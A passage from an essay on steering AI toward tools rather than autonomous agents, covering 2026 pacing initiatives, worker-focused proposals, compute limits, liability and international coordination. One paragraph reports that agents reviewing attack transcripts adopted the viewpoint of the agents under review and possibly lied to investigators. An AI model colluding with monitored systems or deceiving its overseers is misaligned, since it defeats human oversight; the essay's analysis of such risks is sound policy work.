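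The arithmetic is right, but it compares gains rather than final positions. With the tool, both people and the agent plan at 12, and people still own the computers. The agent would overtake them only if it had some other advantage, such as speed or the ability to run many copies. Speed is the more serious advantage, because an agent could consult a planning tool thousands of times while a committee read one answer.

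The danger also depends on the tool. A protein structure is of little use to an agent trying to take over a company, but a program that finds weaknesses in software could be very useful. People could use that program first, however, and repair the weaknesses before such an agent existed. Building agents early would also mean accepting a danger now to reduce one that might never come, so it makes sense only if agents are close to inevitable. By 2026 the choice is partly out of date, since companies such as Google already connect agents to scientific tools. The objection is still a good reason to control which powerful tools software can use without a person involved.

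Another objection is that people may need agents to defend themselves against other agents. According to the podcast SuperDataScience, Hugging Face detected and analysed the July attack largely with its own AI. METR also used agents to study more than a thousand very long transcripts, and says it could not have done the investigation in the time available without them. But its agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. The investigators could not rule out that the reviewing agents had lied.

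These cases show that defenders need speed and automatic analysis, but a system can have both without a long horizon. A program that detects an intrusion, blocks an account and alerts an engineer finishes its job in seconds. Developers could also divide a search for weaknesses into thousands of short jobs and let people decide what to repair. An attacker that planned for weeks might still get round defences that respond to one event at a time, and nobody has measured how large that disadvantage is.

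## How the direction could be changed and kept

Governments and companies can try to change how fast AI develops or what kind gets built. If every AI company took twice as long to build its next agent, the pace would halve, but they would still be building agents. If they spent the same money on scientific models and assistants for nurses instead, the direction would change, even at the same pace. Almost all the well-known initiatives of 2026 concern pace.

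### The 2026 initiatives

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they wanted the ability to slow down if necessary and did not ask for a pause. The signatories expressed no preference between tools and agents.

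Dario Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing did not mean halting training. On 30 November, he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

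One part of that outline does concern direction. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. He wants to prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement, which would automate one job, AI research, end to end. But the restriction on each model would expire, so it would only delay this automation.

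The delay would also be short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, assumed that the waiting period began in January 2027 and covered every improvement. In his group's model, the wait delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both figures are very uncertain. Anthropic has promised only a 14-day wait, as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate.

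President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. At a 3 December meeting, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

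Some of these controls would restrain agents, since the companies have to prevent models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. But a company could honour the whole accord and still sell an agent that replaces accountants, as long as the agent stayed within the systems its users had opened to it. The administration may say more about its intentions in a report on AI's risks and opportunities. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) puts the report's deadline at 120 days after 4 October, in early February.

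A petition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, does address the direction of AI development, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. It had more than 50,000 signatories by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Even this prohibition would leave most of the dispute over jobs unresolved, because a system doesn't have to be superintelligent to do an accountant's work.

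### Nine proposals for helping workers

*Building pro-worker AI*, by Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, contains the most detailed plan for favouring tools. Most of its nine proposals would change how much developers and employers can earn from tools, without forbidding anything.

| Proposal | Who could act | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on health care and education | Governments | Support goes where useful tools already look possible |
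| Build AI expertise in government | Federal and state governments | Officials can set goals and judge products |
| Direct grants to worthwhile AI | Research funders | More developers work on pro-worker projects |
| Hold prize competitions | Research and purchasing agencies | Several teams compete to reach a set goal |
| Even out taxes | Congress | Hiring and training become cheaper relative to software |
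| Enforce competition law | Competition authorities | Firms with other business models can survive |
| Give workers a voice | Legislatures, employers and unions | Workers influence how employers use AI |
| Discourage "expertise theft" | Legislatures | Workers control the use of their know-how |
| Loosen licensing rules | State governments | More people can do work that tools put within their reach |

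The last proposal could easily have the wrong effect. If a state lets nurses with a good diagnostic tool do some of a doctor's work, more people can use the tool. But if the state also drops the requirement that a licensed person be responsible for the diagnosis, a clinic could give the whole job to an AI agent.

### Public money for scientific data

AlphaFold learned from an archive that public funders and thousands of laboratories had built over decades. Governments could pay for similar archives in other fields, where no single company would benefit enough to pay for one itself.

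The largest current programme of this kind is the US Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 and the Department of Energy leads. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, including computing and access to models. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year.

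Some of the projects fit the AlphaFold pattern well. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) describes a University of California San Diego project to expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to train AI models. Researchers at Northeastern University will develop an assistant for operating a rare isotope separator, which they hope will free hundreds of research hours a year. The 12 awards average about $13 million, roughly a thousandth of the estimated cost of the protein structures that made AlphaFold possible.

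It is unclear how much of the Genesis money is new. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the programme's director, Darío Gil, disputed claims that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. Gil calls Genesis a decade-long endeavour, but Congress funds it a year at a time. By late November, Congress had not passed a budget for 2027, and both chambers had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for work related to Genesis.

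Genesis also shows how a subsidy for science can speed up the development of agents. Gil spoke in February of "agentic workflows" that take on a complex chain of scientific steps. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a plan for AI to do everything from forming hypotheses to analysing results, and lists Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the partners. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre had recommended an "Apollo project" that would include public investment in AI for science and produce systems that people control. Genesis, by contrast, supports both tools and agents.

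Funders can limit this effect by choosing what to pay for. Computing credits and subscriptions to general models give money or experience to the companies that build agents. RNA measurements can help an agent study RNA, but they will do little to improve its office work.

### Public buyers and taxes

Governments pay for roughly half of American health care and most schooling, so their purchasing rules strongly affect which AI products sell in those fields. A health programme could refuse to pay for a tool unless nurses who used it made fewer mistakes than nurses who didn't. It might have to fund the trials itself, because testing people with AI costs more than testing AI alone. But it should not insist that the nurse always makes the final decision, since Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that this makes outcomes worse when the AI is better at the task than the nurse.

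Acemoglu and colleagues recommend prize competitions for research and purchasing, like those of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2004 DARPA offered a prize for a driverless vehicle that could cross a stretch of desert. No vehicle finished that year, but five did in 2005, and the leader of the winning team later started Google's driverless car project. The prize worked well, and it helped create a machine that replaces drivers because DARPA had asked for one. A prize meant to help workers would have to reward what people achieve with the machine.

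Tax changes need only one legislature, but they can easily miss their target. Congress could cut taxes on wages, give employers credit for training, or stop letting firms deduct the full cost of equipment and software immediately. Higher taxes on software would fall on tools as well as agents. In the earlier example, the tool cost $5 a case, the agent $10, and each of the agent's errors $1,000. A 20% tax on software adds $1 to the tool and $2 to the agent, so the agent's error rate must fall to 4.4%, instead of 4.5%, before the firm switches to it. A wage tax that adds $10 to a case the worker handles alone adds only $5 when the tool halves her time. Removing that tax lowers the switching point from 5% to 4.5%, which would still change few decisions.

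### What officials can predict

AEI, a free-market American think tank, objects that officials lack the specialised knowledge to pick winning technologies or foresee how they will affect workers. Spreadsheets created careers in financial analysis, and satellite navigation helped launch ride-hailing and delivery apps. A government that designed AI around today's jobs might prevent new kinds of job from appearing. AEI would rather the government invested in training, kept markets competitive and strengthened safety nets. It also repeats Gans's demand that economists identify a market failure first.

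This is a strong objection to grants that depend on deciding which products are pro-worker, which the three economists admit they can't always do. It is much weaker against measures that require no forecast. Congress can tax labour and software more equally without knowing which AI products will succeed. If a law let employees charge for recordings of their work, they and their employers would set the price. Public hospitals, which have to buy something anyway, could try several products and stop paying for the ones that fail, though they would need the expertise the economists want governments to build.

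At a discussion in February, summarised in The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), Acemoglu said that leaving all the steering of AI to government would not work and that researchers in the industry also had to change their priorities. Autor spoke only of steering AI "modestly".

### Limits on computing power

Aguirre wants to restrain agents directly. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes limits of 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations) for training an AI system and 10^20 FLOP per second for running it. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 operations per second, so the speed limit equals roughly 100,000 of these chips at full capacity. Together they would reach the training limit in about four months. Epoch AI estimated that xAI had used about half the training limit for Grok 4 in 2025, so the limit would probably constrain the largest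 developers immediately.

Governments could enforce these limits through AI chips, which only a few companies can make. Many phones already contain security hardware that accepts only approved software. An AI chip could similarly be designed to run only in an approved location or to connect only to chips on an approved list. It could also stop after a set amount of computing until a regulator renewed its permission. The regulator would see how much computing a company did, but would not need access to its data or models.

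Aguirre acknowledges that computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. He thinks the limit would probably have to be quite low to prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. Better algorithms would also weaken the limit. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, the limit would have to fall to 1/27 of its original level within three years to have the same effect.

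A limit on computing also doesn't separate tools from agents. A pure predictor like LawZero's would reach the limit as soon as an agent of the same size, and a small agent could operate below it. The limit would still favor narrow tools over the largest general systems, because training AlphaFold 2 took less than a ten-thousandth of the permitted amount.

### Stricter liability

Aguirre's liability proposal separates tools from agents more directly. Someone harmed by an AI system now generally has to show that a company was at fault. He proposes strict liability for systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, so companies would pay for the harm however careful they were. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any of the companies responsible. Executives could face personal penalties for gross negligence.

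A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, small or reliably controllable, so it would have a financial reason to leave out at least one of the three dangerous properties.

Liability could affect firms much more than a tax would. Suppose each of the agent's errors costs the employer $1,000, as before, and costs other people another $1,000, for which nobody now has to compensate them. If the developer had to pay that second $1,000 and passed it on in its price, the firm would switch to the agent once its error rate fell to 2.25%, instead of 4.5%. This would only postpone replacement until agents improved. The developer would owe nothing if its agent took over an accountant's job without harming anyone else, because the law does not normally award damages for losing a job to a machine.

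Liability is also weak against catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Aguirre would therefore let judges halt dangerous work, and he wants licensing to follow. Amodei supports regulation too, but he says companies should pay only when they fail to take reasonable care. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him on this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees. Under that rule, a careful developer would have no special reason to choose a tool over an agent.

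### Where to draw the line

Both strict liability and licensing depend on someone deciding which systems are autonomous. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Aguirre sorts systems into tiers by how many of the three properties they have in a strong form. AlphaFold has only one of these, expert-level ability, so its developer would need no permission to train it. A system with two would need registration, a documented argument that it was safe, and independent audits before release. A system with all three would need government approval before training and an off switch that nobody could remove.

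Aguirre calls a system strongly autonomous if it can do tasks of many steps without much human oversight, or "can easily be made to" do so. Whether a capable general model meets this definition depends almost entirely on the last condition, because a programmer can write a simple scaffold for such tasks in a day. If regulators read the definition strictly, nearly every leading chatbot counts as an agent, and almost no general tool qualifies for the lighter rules. If they instead go by how the developer sells the model, they will approve chatbots that customers can quickly turn into agents.

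Regulators could instead set a maximum time horizon, say one hour, and test each model in a good scaffold. But errors in METR's human times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a model measured at one hour might have a true horizon between 26 minutes and 2.3 hours. Someone might also write a better scaffold a month after the test, which could push the model over the limit.

Inspecting training records is more promising. A rule could forbid reinforcement learning on long tasks unless an overseer judged each step, as in MONA. Amodei's embedded evaluators could check compliance, since he wants them to examine training as well as finished models. However, Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. And if a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can train it further.

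Inspectors could also look at how customers use a model and check whether a person approves its actions. This would catch a large firm that had openly handed its claims department to an AI agent, but it would be less effective against one that employed someone to approve the agent's actions without reviewing them.

Narrow systems are easy to classify as tools, because a program that returns only atomic positions can't run a company. For general models, regulators could combine training records with usage logs and apply the rule to the few largest developers. This would catch most commercial agents, but not people who ran downloaded models on their own computers. Classification can be less exact for subsidies, because a funder who misclassifies a project wastes a grant, while a regulator who makes the same mistake may ban a useful tool or permit a dangerous agent.

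### Who has to agree

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each choose between building tools and building agents. Each gains 3 if both choose tools and 2 if both choose agents. If only one chooses agents, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each company does better by choosing agents whatever its rival does, but both would prefer that neither build agents than that both do.

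A penalty for building agents can change this. If the penalty is more than 1, a company does better by keeping to tools, as long as it trusts its rival to do the same. If the penalty is more than 2, keeping to tools is better whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to be twice as large to have the same effect.

A legislature can impose such penalties within one country. But lawmakers behind three of the strongest state AI laws wrote, in a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), that coordination to pace AI is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Competition law may hinder coordination, and Amodei says some forms of it will need government support. Coordination also conflicts with the increased competition that Acemoglu and colleagues want, because an agreement among ten companies is harder to reach and enforce than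 one among three.

Between countries, no court could collect the fine. Aguirre suggests the United States first stop the largest training runs on its own, but reserve the right to resume if others refuse to follow. It would then negotiate an agreement with China and other countries that make advanced chips, and an international agency would monitor computing. Countries that didn't join would lose access to the best chips. This threat would work only while the signatories controlled the supply, so China would have to sign.

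Neither government has shown much interest. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". The two countries have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but far from a limit on agents. Lifland wants the United States to pause anyway while it negotiates, and to resume as slowly as it safely can if China refuses.

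Most measures that favour tools need no such agreement. A country can pay for an RNA database without conceding anything to its rivals, and a school system can buy tools for teachers whatever other school systems do.

### A picture of 2035

The Tool AI Pathway, a scenario covering the years up to 2035, is the fullest description of a world in which people build AI as tools. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with emerging technology, published it in 2025. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviewing experts, including Aguirre and the economist Anton Korinek. In the scenario, developers keep making AI more powerful but design it to assist people and limit how far it can act on its own, and people get many of the benefits they expected from AGI (Foresight Institute). A companion scenario describes decentralised development with an emphasis on defensive technologies.

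Petrini and Erkers present both scenarios as starting points for criticism, not predictions. They paired the scenarios with forecasting questions that the public could answer. In its notes to a podcast with Erkers, the Future of Life Institute describes the tool pathway as putting human oversight and democratic control first, and mentions a trade-off between safety and speed.

The pathway's weakest assumption is that powerful general systems will keep their limited agency. Their developers might intend this, but users can run the systems in a loop to make them more autonomous, and some would gain from it. The pathway also needs rival companies and countries to hold back for about ten years, though they have so far agreed only on audits and a hotline. Its assumption about benefits is more plausible for medicine, where trials take up much of the time, than for very fast economic growth.

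Companies were already selling agents when the scenario appeared, and many more firms use them now. A government that wanted to follow this path today would have to persuade those firms to stop using agents that work, which is harder than persuading them not to start.

### Making a choice last

Tools and agents share most of their AI models, chips and staff, so a company that had switched to building tools could cheaply switch back to agents when a subsidy ended or a law changed. Economic models of clean technology, in which a temporary subsidy can permanently redirect research, may therefore overstate how long a subsidy's effect would last in general AI. They fit narrow scientific tools better.

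Rules can also be repealed quickly. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. That requirement was weaker than Aguirre's. A limit on computing would be even harder to maintain, because regulators would have to tighten it repeatedly as companies had more to gain from breaking it.

Public databases should last longer, because nobody has to renew a measurement once it is published. Purchasing can also last if it gives people a reason to defend it. Teachers who rely on a good tool, and the companies that sell it, would probably resist a plan to replace the teachers and the tool with an agent. They would resist less if the agent clearly taught children better, and a government might then be right to overrule them.
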